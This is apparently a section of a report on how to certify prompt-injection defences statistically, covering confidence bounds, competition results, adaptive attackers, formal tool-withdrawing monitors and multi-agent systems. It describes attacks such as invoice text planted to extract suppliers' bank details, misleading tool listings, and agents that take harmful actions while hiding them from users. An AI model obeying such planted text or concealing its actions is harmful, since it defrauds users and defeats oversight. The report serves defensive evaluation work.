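Suppose the company improves its guard, and the new version stops every one of *n* new attacks. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Any *p* that makes this chance less than 5% is hard to reconcile with the result, so the upper bound at 95% confidence is

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below a ceiling α, with a chance δ of being wrong, a tester therefore needs

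$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

failure-free runs. For a ceiling of 5% at 95% confidence, that is 59. A test can also allow a few failures, but it then has to be longer.

| Ceiling on the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The certificate imagined earlier for the invoice system limited the chance that at least one of ten invoices discloses a record to 5%. If the ten attempts are independent, this allows a leakage rate of at most 0.51% per invoice, and showing that takes 585 runs without a leak. The company's 600 runs would have been just enough if none had leaked. One leak would have raised the upper bound to 0.79% per invoice, or 7.6% for ten.

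The same rule limits claims about false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tried to set alarm thresholds for monitors that read a model's internal activations. One benchmark had only 23 independent safe task templates for calibration, and even a 10% ceiling on false alarms requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no usable threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao treats the resulting false-positive rate of zero as an abstention, because a monitor that is switched off would have the same rate.

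All these numbers assume that the tester runs one test on one fixed system, with attacks that the developers have not used to improve it. Testing many versions and keeping the best breaks this assumption, because one may pass by luck. To account for this, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) keeps separate data for certification and divides the permitted chance of error, δ, among all the prompts it tries. If a company tries 20 versions, each gets a δ of 0.25% instead of 5%, and supporting a 1% ceiling takes 597 clean runs instead of 299. *C-SafeGen* (2026) also limits the combined chance of error when it certifies several configurations of a guarded text generator.

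### Repeated scenarios

Testers often run each scenario several times because a model can respond differently to the same input. Suppose the company's 600 attack runs consisted of 60 invoices, each sent ten times. Those runs would not be 600 independent tests, because an invoice that deceives the document reader once will probably do so again.

A common remedy is to resample by scenario, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

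1. Draw 60 invoices at random from the 60 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten runs of each invoice drawn, and calculate the miss rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The answer depends on where the 12 misses fell.

| Where the 12 misses fell | Interval if runs were independent | Interval from resampling by scenario |
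|---|---|---|
| One miss on each of 12 invoices | 1.0% to 3.5% | about 1% to 3% |
| Ten misses on one invoice, two on another | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0% to nearly 6% |

In the second case, nearly everything depends on how many invoices like the worst one exist, and the test found only one.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a study of multi-agent systems. One experiment tested whether statements about a message's source make an agent more willing to take a protected action, such as paying an expense claim. It produced 1,800 model calls from 60 base tasks, because each task appeared with a true and a false version of the hidden facts, five kinds of source information and three models. Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 resamples of whole tasks. When the claim was false, showing a verified identity lowered the rate at which Nvidia's Nemotron model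 chose the protected action by 50 percentage points, with an interval from 36.7 to 63.3. The interval is wide for an experiment with 1,800 calls because each side of the comparison covers only 60 tasks.

More repetitions would not have narrowed it much. With *k* scenarios and *m* runs of each, the variance of the average rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{km},$$

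where the first term comes from differences between scenarios and the second from inconsistent results on the same scenario. Repetition reduces just the second term, which is enough only for a claim about those particular scenarios. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, propose a family of models, generalized linear mixed models, that can estimate the two parts separately. NIST gives an example from a reasoning benchmark. Language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. Their answers to any one table question were more consistent, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add more questions to the first set, while repeating questions would help more with the second.

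Resampling fails when there are no misses, because every resample also has none and the interval runs from zero to zero. Zhu and colleagues warn about such degenerate intervals. The zero-failure rule still works if the company counts invoices instead of runs. If none of 60 invoices gets through in any of its ten runs, the upper bound is 4.9%, about ten times the 0.5% that 600 independent runs would support.

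The company may have to group its tests even more broadly. If all 600 invoices came from 12 templates, and the guard treats all versions of a template alike, the company has only 12 independent tests. Zero failures would then show only that the failure rate is below 22%. *PACE*, where several attacks share a task, likewise resamples whole tasks rather than individual attacks.

### Certifying a distribution of attacks

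Researchers have based a form of certification on these bounds. They define a probability distribution over prompts or attacks, draw independent samples from it, judge each result a success or failure, and calculate a bound on the probability of failure. The number of samples needed does not depend on how many attacks the distribution contains, so a few hundred runs can support a claim about a distribution of billions of possible inputs.

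In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk that a model reveals harmful information when a user gradually leads it there over a conversation. They point out that the 100 questions in 20 five-question test conversations can be combined into ten billion five-question sequences. Their method links similar questions in a graph and samples sequences in three ways. The first picks questions at random. The second follows a path through the graph, which sometimes must end on a harmful question. The third usually moves closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses. A second model judges whether any response reveals the harmful information. For the worst model they tested, the lower bound of the 95% interval for the risk was as high as 70%.

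Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, certify how an agent chooses tools when outsiders can add entries to the catalogue. In their main set-up, a search component picks ten of 300 tools, and a language model chooses one from their names and descriptions. A second model, acting as the outsider, adds five misleading entries in each of ten rounds, taking into account the agent's last choice. It can copy a genuine tool's inputs, replace letters with look-alikes or append a label such as "[official]". A trial succeeds only if the agent chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds. They calculate a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound from 1,000 trials.

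In two of the five kinds of test, the probability of success was at most about 20%, but the agents chose correctly 71% to 77% of the time from a clean catalogue. Part of this gap arises because the first figure covers ten choices and the second covers only one. For a single round with misleading entries, the bounds were 50% and 55%, compared with 81% for the clean catalogue.

Yeon and colleagues show that the agent succeeds at most 20% of the time, and Wang and colleagues show that a model fails at least 70% of the time. Both bounds are convincing evidence of weakness because one realistic distribution of attacks is enough to show that a system is unsafe. A buyer needs a lower bound on success instead. An upper bound of 20% from 1,000 trials implies an observed success rate of about 18%, so the corresponding lower bound would be about 16%.

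Yeon and colleagues treat a whole ten-round sequence as one trial, so they don't have to combine separate bounds for each step. Combining them can give a weak bound, because the product of separate guarantees for each message shrinks as a conversation gets longer. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a better bound, about twice the simple product in one of its examples, by using the fact that conversations stay within a topic for several turns. Testing whole runs is easier when the tester can do enough of them.

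### A vendor's "certified" bound

Companies have begun to advertise such bounds. In April 2026 VectorCertain announced that its product SecureAgent had stopped all 5,857 attacks in a test of 7,000 scenarios. It reported a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 99.65% on the detection and prevention rate, and its later releases gave the confidence level as 99.7%.

The calculation is easy to repeat. With no failures in 5,857 independent attacks, the lower bound at that confidence level is

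$$0.003^{1/5857} \approx 99.90\%.$$

The test counts therefore support a higher rate than the advertised 99.65%, for which about 1,660 attacks without a failure would have been enough. The arithmetic gives no reason to doubt the claim, so the claim's usefulness depends on what the company tested.

The 99.65% bound pools seven categories of attack. VectorCertain reports stopping all 839 credential-theft attacks, which alone support a bound of only 99.3%. That figure is more relevant to a buyer worried mainly about stolen passwords. VectorCertain repeats the 99.65% in a release about agents that expand their own permissions and attributes it to all 7,000 scenarios, but 1,143 of those were not attacks and cannot count towards a block rate.

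The same release reports nine false positives and says SecureAgent handled 95.2% of legitimate operations correctly. These figures imply about 188 legitimate cases, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 9%. The "certified" figure covers only attacks, and there is much less evidence about how often SecureAgent blocks legitimate work.

The 839 credential-theft attacks fall into seven sub-categories, so they may not be independent tests. If SecureAgent treats every attack in a sub-category alike, they would amount to seven tests and would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 35%. The effective number of tests is probably somewhere between seven and 839, and a buyer would need to see the scenarios to estimate it.

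VectorCertain devised the seven attack categories itself from behaviour described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, and states that Anthropic published no such list. The bound applies to further scenarios of the kind the company generated, but an agent running on Mythos, or a person attacking SecureAgent, might choose different ones.

### The attacker's choice

A perfectly executed test has the same limit. Let *f(a)* be the chance that attack *a* succeeds, and let *D* be the distribution from which the tester draws attacks. The certificate bounds an average, while an attacker looks for the best attack available:

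$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[f(a)] \quad\text{compared with}\quad \max_a f(a).$$

Suppose one attack text in a thousand always gets past the invoice guard and the others never do. The average miss rate is 0.1%, and the guard has a 74% chance of stopping all 299 attacks in a test for a 1% ceiling. The resulting certificate would be correct, but an attacker who finds the right text will succeed every time. Statistical certification is attractive when there are too many possible inputs to test them all, but then there can also be many such texts. A 1% ceiling on ten billion equally likely conversations still allows a hundred million harmful ones.

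Adding a more capable attacker to the distribution helps, but the bound then depends on how capable that attacker is. Yeon and colleagues compared three ways of generating misleading tools with the same number of queries. In the test with falsely authoritative tools, the upper bound on the agent's success was 43% when the generator produced candidates in parallel and kept the best, 37% when it changed one candidate repeatedly, and 20% when it could react to the agent's choices. The choice of attacker mattered far more than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points in 1,000 trials. They acknowledge that a stronger generator, such as one with access to the model's internals, might lower the bound further. They also had people check 200 of the judge's decisions, and correcting the errors moved the bounds in the two hardest tests by up to five points, which is also more than the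 sampling error.

The word "certified" can hide how much a result depends on the data used to obtain it. *Position*, a paper on certified robustness in machine learning, warns of security risks when users expect more from a "guaranteed" result than the method provides. Gao describes the certificates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* as "marginal, not adversarial", meaning that they hold on average for cases like those in the calibration data.

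Some methods try to bound the worst case instead. *PROSAC* tests whether a model's risk stays within a limit under the most effective adversarial perturbations, which are deliberate changes to an input. The test requires a limit on the permitted changes, such as a maximum change to each pixel of an image. Yeon and colleagues note that tool descriptions have no natural limit of this kind, because they are ordinary text and an attacker can rewrite them completely. The same is true of invoices. In both cases, the tester has to choose which attacks to sample, and the bound holds only for that choice.

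## Does a block rate hold when the attacker adapts and tries again?

An average can predict ordinary failures. If 2% of last year's invoices were too badly scanned to read, about 2% of this year's probably will be too, because suppliers aren't trying to find out which smudges make a scan unreadable. An attacker does look for such weaknesses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a battery. Safety concerns how often it fails in normal use, while security concerns the worst case, which here means how easily someone can make it fail from a distance.

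The absolute worst case is rarely a practical standard. Shi and colleagues, who test Google's Gemini models, wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees existed only for small models in toy settings, and that most defences just make an attack harder and more expensive. A tester can therefore ask how good an attack someone could find with a given budget of time, money and attempts. The attacker doesn't control everything, though. Someone who plants text in an email usually doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do or what private data it holds, so the text has to work across many situations. With a budget *B*, the attacker's best result is

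$$R(B)=\max_{a\in A(B)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,[f(a,s)],$$

where *A(B)* is the set of attacks the attacker can find with that budget, *s* is the situation and *f(a, s)* is the chance that attack *a* succeeds in it. A rate from a test set, by contrast, averages over attacks as well as situations.

The budget also includes attempts the defender never sees. An attacker who buys the same guard as the invoice company can try hundreds of texts on it in private and send the company only the one that worked, so the company would record a single attempt.

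### New attacks on an old test

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the effect of better attacks on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was then among the most resistant to planted instructions. The tests, described in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack messaging account and a bank. Each scenario combines a legitimate task from the user with a malicious task planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one.

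The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor had. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a team to write new attacks specifically for this model. The team developed them on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks couldn't succeed just by fitting the tasks used to write them. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they were written for the workspace.

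Both measurements used the same model. Testing more of the old attacks would have narrowed the interval around 11% but would not have revealed the 81%. The experiment covers one model that is now old, so neither figure describes current systems, but it shows how far a result on known attacks can be from a result on new ones.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks have bypassed twelve recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and that defences with very low reported attack success have failed in this way.

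### The public competition

One way to get better attacks is to pay people to find them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in scenarios where an agent works on an ordinary task and reads one item that the attacker controls, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

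Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025.

Dziemian and colleagues calculate these rates by dividing successes by all attempts, including those that participants abandoned. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate over all models is 3.2%, but dividing by submissions would give 12.8%. Neither figure is the chance that a determined attacker gets in, because a participant who abandons 199 attempts and succeeds on the next has broken into the system with a success rate of only 0.5%.

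Participants found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35.1%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Requiring the attack to stay hidden also lowers the rates. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, nearly twice the 8.5% measured with that requirement. If nobody at the invoice company reads the agents' final replies, the 16% rate is the relevant one.

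The confidence intervals are very narrow because there were so many attempts. For agents that use tools, the success rate across all models was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. But the interval does not include the uncertainty about who takes part. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models, and the results might have been quite different without that participant.

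Dziemian and colleagues call their competition results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they may be more skilled or have better tools. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, its automated attacker, on an internal copy of the competition's scenarios. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. The competition's rates are therefore an upper bound only for attackers about as able and persistent as its participants.

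A block rate also depends on which model the test attacks were developed against. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5. If the invoice company collected its test attacks by trying them on a weak system, a stronger system could block them all and still fail against attacks developed on a strong one.

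CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because participants keep looking for new weaknesses, which a fixed list of attacks cannot do. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks. (These totals include repeated successes in the same scenario, so they do not show that every scenario would eventually have failed.)

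### Success by number of attempts

CAISI's experiments in January 2025 also tested repeated attacks. They used five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The lower figure means that attacks failed almost every time in some cases and succeeded quickly in others. Results for Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the first-attempt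 rate would imply 38% within ten, which is close, but 99% within 100, which is far too high. It is safer to measure the success rate over repeated attempts than to calculate it from the first-attempt rate.

Opus 4.5 now has at least six published success rates.

| What the rate counts | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Successes when rerunning attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
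| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
| Strong attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| The same, within ten attempts | 33.6% |
| The same, within 100 attempts | 63% |

The tests use different attacks and settings, so the rows are not points on a single curve. But a vendor could truthfully advertise either the first row or the last, and the two would give buyers very different impressions of the model.

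The type of agent can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, an attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

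Developers have since reported much lower rates on Gray Swan's updated benchmark. The rates below come from two system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's safety tests, both released in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives those for the GPT models.

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
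|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not stated | not stated | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not stated | not stated | 27.0% |

The two companies' results are only roughly comparable. Anthropic's figures come from 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's from 1,810, and Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection but tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Still, an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts is a large improvement over the models in the competition.

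Fable 5.1's result depends on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate of a single attempt would be about 0.02% to 0.16%. The true uncertainty is greater, because each attack accounts for about four runs and all of the runs come from 37 scenarios. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. In about half of the coding runs, a filter for cybersecurity risks triggered a switch to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the coding rate applies to the two models and the filter combined. Anthropic found no loss of robustness from the switch.

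Even an attack success rate reported by number of attempts can become outdated while the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. In Anthropic's September results, the model's rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and run the test with its filters on. The larger set of attacks is the most likely reason for the increase, since Anthropic reports that the filters did not make its models easier to attack.

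Gray Swan selected the attacks for the 15 attempts from earlier competitions, and nobody rewrites an attack after seeing how Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra responds. The results therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts, but only partly the effect of adaptation.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the choice of attacker still matters. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models to resist attacks and to test them. In the internal test of indirect injections, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction in failures. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell by a factor of only about three. The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, because converting the Gray Swan rates to single attempts gives a factor of about 3.5. Astra improved much more against the kind of attacker used in its training.

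### Stating the attacker's effort

A tester can address this by reporting a curve that shows how the rate changes with the number of attempts, instead of a single rate. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks, using attackers that probe the model and change their approach over several turns. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The invoice company could likewise report how often its system discloses a supplier's record at least once in 1, 10 or 100 submitted invoices.

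The difference between GPT-Red and the human participants shows that the number of attempts does not fully measure effort. A useful curve would also specify how long the attackers had, what they knew about the guard, whether they could practise on a copy and what tools they used, much as some certification schemes for IT products already do. Allowing attackers ten submissions after two weeks of work with a copy of the guard is a far more demanding test than allowing ten submissions alone.

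The claim also depends on the system under attack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports rates for Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent. The 31.5% is the success rate for single attempts on the model alone. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the rate was 0.5%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that would support an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate, at 95% confidence, for similar scenarios and attackers. This result is strong evidence of progress, but the bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method.

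More failed attempts don't remove this limit. Willison (2026), a software developer, discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, but he still advised against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Keeping the old attacks

A fixed set of attacks is still useful for detecting regressions, which are failures that return after a change to the system. The invoice company can rerun its old test for this purpose, and OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that GPT-6 Astra resists them.

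Such a set becomes less useful over time for comparing good systems. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 had one section on prompt injection, which covered known attacks against connectors, the links between the model and outside services. By September, OpenAI had retired its connector test because recent models scored too close to the maximum.

OpenAI makes its fixed jailbreak tests more informative by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use to generate training data. If the model did much better on the other half, that would suggest it had learned to recognise a familiar attacker's style.

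Fixed attack sets can also be biased against the models they were developed on. Attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it, so Anthropic leaves out models that participants targeted in the competitions. If a buyer compared such a model with a newer one on the same attacks, the result would partly reflect which model the participants had practised on.

### Replacing the rate with an enforced property

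The remaining reply is to base the claim on a rule instead of a block rate. A guard that classifies texts as malicious or benign may get the next one wrong, but a rule that removes the email tool works whatever the text contains, provided the software enforcing the rule is sound. Two papers from 2026 prove what such rules can achieve.

Dongol studies agents in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed plan before the agent reads any untrusted content. A language model then does work such as summarising an email, while a separate monitor allows or denies every tool call. In the proof, the attacker chooses which texts the model obeys and when, so the result does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

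It is surprisingly hard to define security for such an agent. One could demand that nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's private data, but this would rule out a calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Consider two runs that differ only in the user's secrets, σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other. If an attacker sends the same content in both and sees different results, the attacker can tell the secrets apart, which counts as a leak. The agent is relatively secure if

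$$\text{leak}_{\text{agent}}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{leak}_{\text{reference}}(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$$

for every pair of secrets. In other words, the injection must not let the attacker distinguish anything that the normal task would never reveal. The attacker may send the reference agent different content, so an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar is acceptable if an ordinary meeting request would have got the same answer.

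The main result, the fence theorem, concerns a monitor that withdraws tools:

1. The agent asks to read its first piece of untrusted content.
2. As the monitor allows the read, it revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call, and never grants those tools again.
3. If the model obeys an injected instruction, the monitor silently refuses the call.
4. The attacker therefore sees only what the reference agent would also have produced.

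Dongol proves that this makes every plan relatively secure for runs that end, if each injection is a single tool call and the times at which the model follows an injection are fixed in advance. The attacker in the theorem sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The proof is part of about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, which checks each step by computer. With an extra condition, the theorem also covers agents that run indefinitely.

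In the invoice system, a fence of this kind would stop the hidden request for other suppliers' bank details however the attacker worded it. It would also stop the confirmation email, because the system has to read the invoice before sending it. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is also relatively secure. A developer therefore still needs the false-positive rate to check that the agent completes its tasks.

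Requiring a person's approval can let a system keep its email tool, but the protection depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the next email without fixing its content, and an attacker uses that approval to send private data through an injected instruction. If the user approves the exact text, the attacker can't send anything else. But an attacker who can measure when the email arrives may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

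The theorem depends on seven assumptions about the software that runs the agent. For example, the model must be able to reach tools only through the monitor, and refused calls must have no effect the attacker can see. Outsiders must not be able to write to sources the plan treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations can't be one of those sources. An assessor can check whether the software meets these assumptions, which is a more definite task than guessing what text an attacker will write next.

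The definition also permits some serious disclosures. Suppose the normal task tells a stranger whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right. For any two PINs, there is a guess that would get different replies from the reference agent. An injection that reveals the whole PIN in one reply therefore counts as relatively secure, although a single normal reply would usually reveal very little. Dongol gives a stricter definition that excludes this case, but the fence theorem as stated uses the weaker one.

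Dongol's proofs don't cover multi-agent systems, such as the invoice system with its four agents, or attacks that make an agent act without leaking anything, such as one that sends a payment to the wrong account. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) design a certifier for such payments. This program compares the payee, account and amount with evidence from several sources and allows the payment only if the evidence is sufficient.

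Pandey and colleagues assume that an attacker can corrupt at most *k* independent sources. Before the system reads any untrusted evidence, the user's trusted instructions fix the type of action, the transaction, the permitted sources and the maximum amount. The certifier then considers every payment consistent with those instructions and with at most *k* corrupt sources. They prove that executing a payment is safe exactly when it is the only such payment. If there are two, the same evidence could have arisen either way, and either payment might be wrong.

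Suppose three independent sources report the payee's name and one may be corrupt. Two report Smith Ltd and one reports Smyth Ltd. Smyth could be right only if two sources were corrupt, so the certifier can accept Smith. With just two sources that disagree, either one might be corrupt and the certifier has to stop. In general, *N* independent sources can settle the value despite *k* corrupt ones if

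$$N > 2k.$$

Two corrupt sources therefore require at least five in total.

Sources count as independent only if an attacker would have to corrupt them separately. If the company's purchase order and supplier list are in one database, a single break-in could change both, so they count as one source. Some facts, often including the account number on an invoice, come from only one source. The certifier then relies on what Pandey and colleagues call a trusted anchor, which here means that the bank must confirm that the account matches the payee's name, and the account must be on a list the company approved earlier. This would stop the genuine-looking invoice with an attacker's account number, but it would also block payments to an honest supplier's new account until someone added it to the list.

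Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier with five models. Each model processed 80 payments with five sources, and an injection had corrupted one source in 54 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted every injection, but the other four models followed every one. Without the certifier, agents using those four models made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of the attacks. With it, none of the five made an unsafe payment, and at most 3.8% of the clean payments stopped unnecessarily.

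Zero failures in 54 attacks would by itself support only an upper bound of 5.4% on each model's failure rate. The stronger claim comes from the theorem, which assumes that attackers cannot forge a source's identity, alter the trusted anchors or mix evidence from different transactions. It also assumes that the system reads uncorrupted sources correctly. That is the hardest assumption to guarantee when the same model reads all the documents, because one systematic mistake could affect every source at once. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested a fully adaptive attacker against live models.

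It is also uncommon to have enough independent evidence. Pandey and colleagues found that, of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, only about 15% appeared to have three or more independent authorities behind their listing, and about three quarters had just one. Of the 450 software packages they also examined, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from. But two of those records depended on GitHub, the site that hosted the code, so none of the packages had three. Two independent sources can reveal that one is corrupt, but not which one. A payment agent with so little evidence has to stop and ask a person or rely on an approved list, and an attacker who can edit that list doesn't need to deceive the model.

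## Do rates for single agents and final outputs describe the whole system?

The prompt-injection rates Anthropic and OpenAI publish mostly describe a single agent. The invoice company runs four agents, which act on text other agents have written. Even if each agent had a low attack success rate when tested alone, the company could not calculate the whole system's rate from those four figures, because one agent can pass an attack on to another or stop it.

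### What interaction adds

Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction can contribute to a security failure.

| Role of interaction | Example in the invoice system | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited: the failure is much the same without interaction | Planted text makes the document reader report a wrong due date | One agent with the same task |
| Amplified: interaction makes the failure likelier or more harmful | The document reader passes a planted request to the database agent, which can open more records | One agent with the same task |
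| Created by combination | Two invoices each contain half of a request, and the orchestrator joins them | Each half alone, then both together |
| Exists only between agents | Two agents that should approve large payments independently copy each other's answers | The same agents with and without sight of each other's answers |

Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations and found 21 that study inherited or amplified failures. Only six of these also test the attack on a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works against a particular multi-agent system, but it might have worked just as well against one agent. Pooling the evaluations wouldn't resolve this, because the 13 that compute an attack success rate count different things.

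Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with several in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave the same harmful requests to different arrangements of agents and recorded how far each request got. The table shows their results for 100 harmful browsing tasks with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, except for the last column, which comes from 42 ordinary tasks.

| Arrangement | Refused in planning | Refused in execution | Harmful action, task unfinished | Harmful task completed | Ordinary tasks completed |
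|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 1% | 14% | 10% | 92.9% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 94% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 83.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 40% | 2% | 20% | 38% | 95.2% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 45% | 2% | 22% | 31% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists without an orchestrator | 78% | 4% | 11% | 7% | 81.0% |

The system with two specialists completed nearly four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent, and slightly more ordinary ones. Hagag and colleagues attribute the increase in harmful tasks to the orchestrator splitting a harmful request into clicks and form entries, so that each specialist sees only a harmless step. Specialists that work without an orchestrator all see the whole request and can refuse it.

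No arrangement was safest on every type of task. A chain of four specialists completed 42.5% of the requests to write harmful code, compared with 9.4% for one agent. On desktop tasks, the rate rose from 4.5% to 9.1% with an orchestrator and four specialists, a difference of only two tasks out of 44.

Newer models resisted much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks in any arrangement and none of the coding ones, so the effect may be small in a system built on current models. The requests also came from a malicious user, and the systems had no separate guards. The experiment shows that a single agent's rate can be a poor guide to the system's rate, but it doesn't measure how much more vulnerable the invoice company's agents are to text planted in an invoice.

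An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that the difference may arise when agents rewrite the messages they pass on. They sent a claim to an agent along different routes through other agents. When the final message was the same on every route, none of 27 comparisons showed a clear effect of ten percentage points or more. When the agents along the way could rewrite the message, the results varied. In one setting, changing the route lowered the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and raised it by 6.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. If the invoice company tested its payment agent only with messages written by its own staff, it would miss any changes the document reader makes to a message before it reaches the payment agent.

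The set of agents in a system can also change. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 evaluations use a fixed set of agents, and the other two let the system start a few more under the same administrator. These evaluations provide little evidence about an invoice system that starts exchanging messages with its suppliers' agents. A claim such as "the system tolerates one compromised agent in four" also depends on who may join, since an attacker who can add agents can increase the compromised fraction.

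### Other paths and lasting effects

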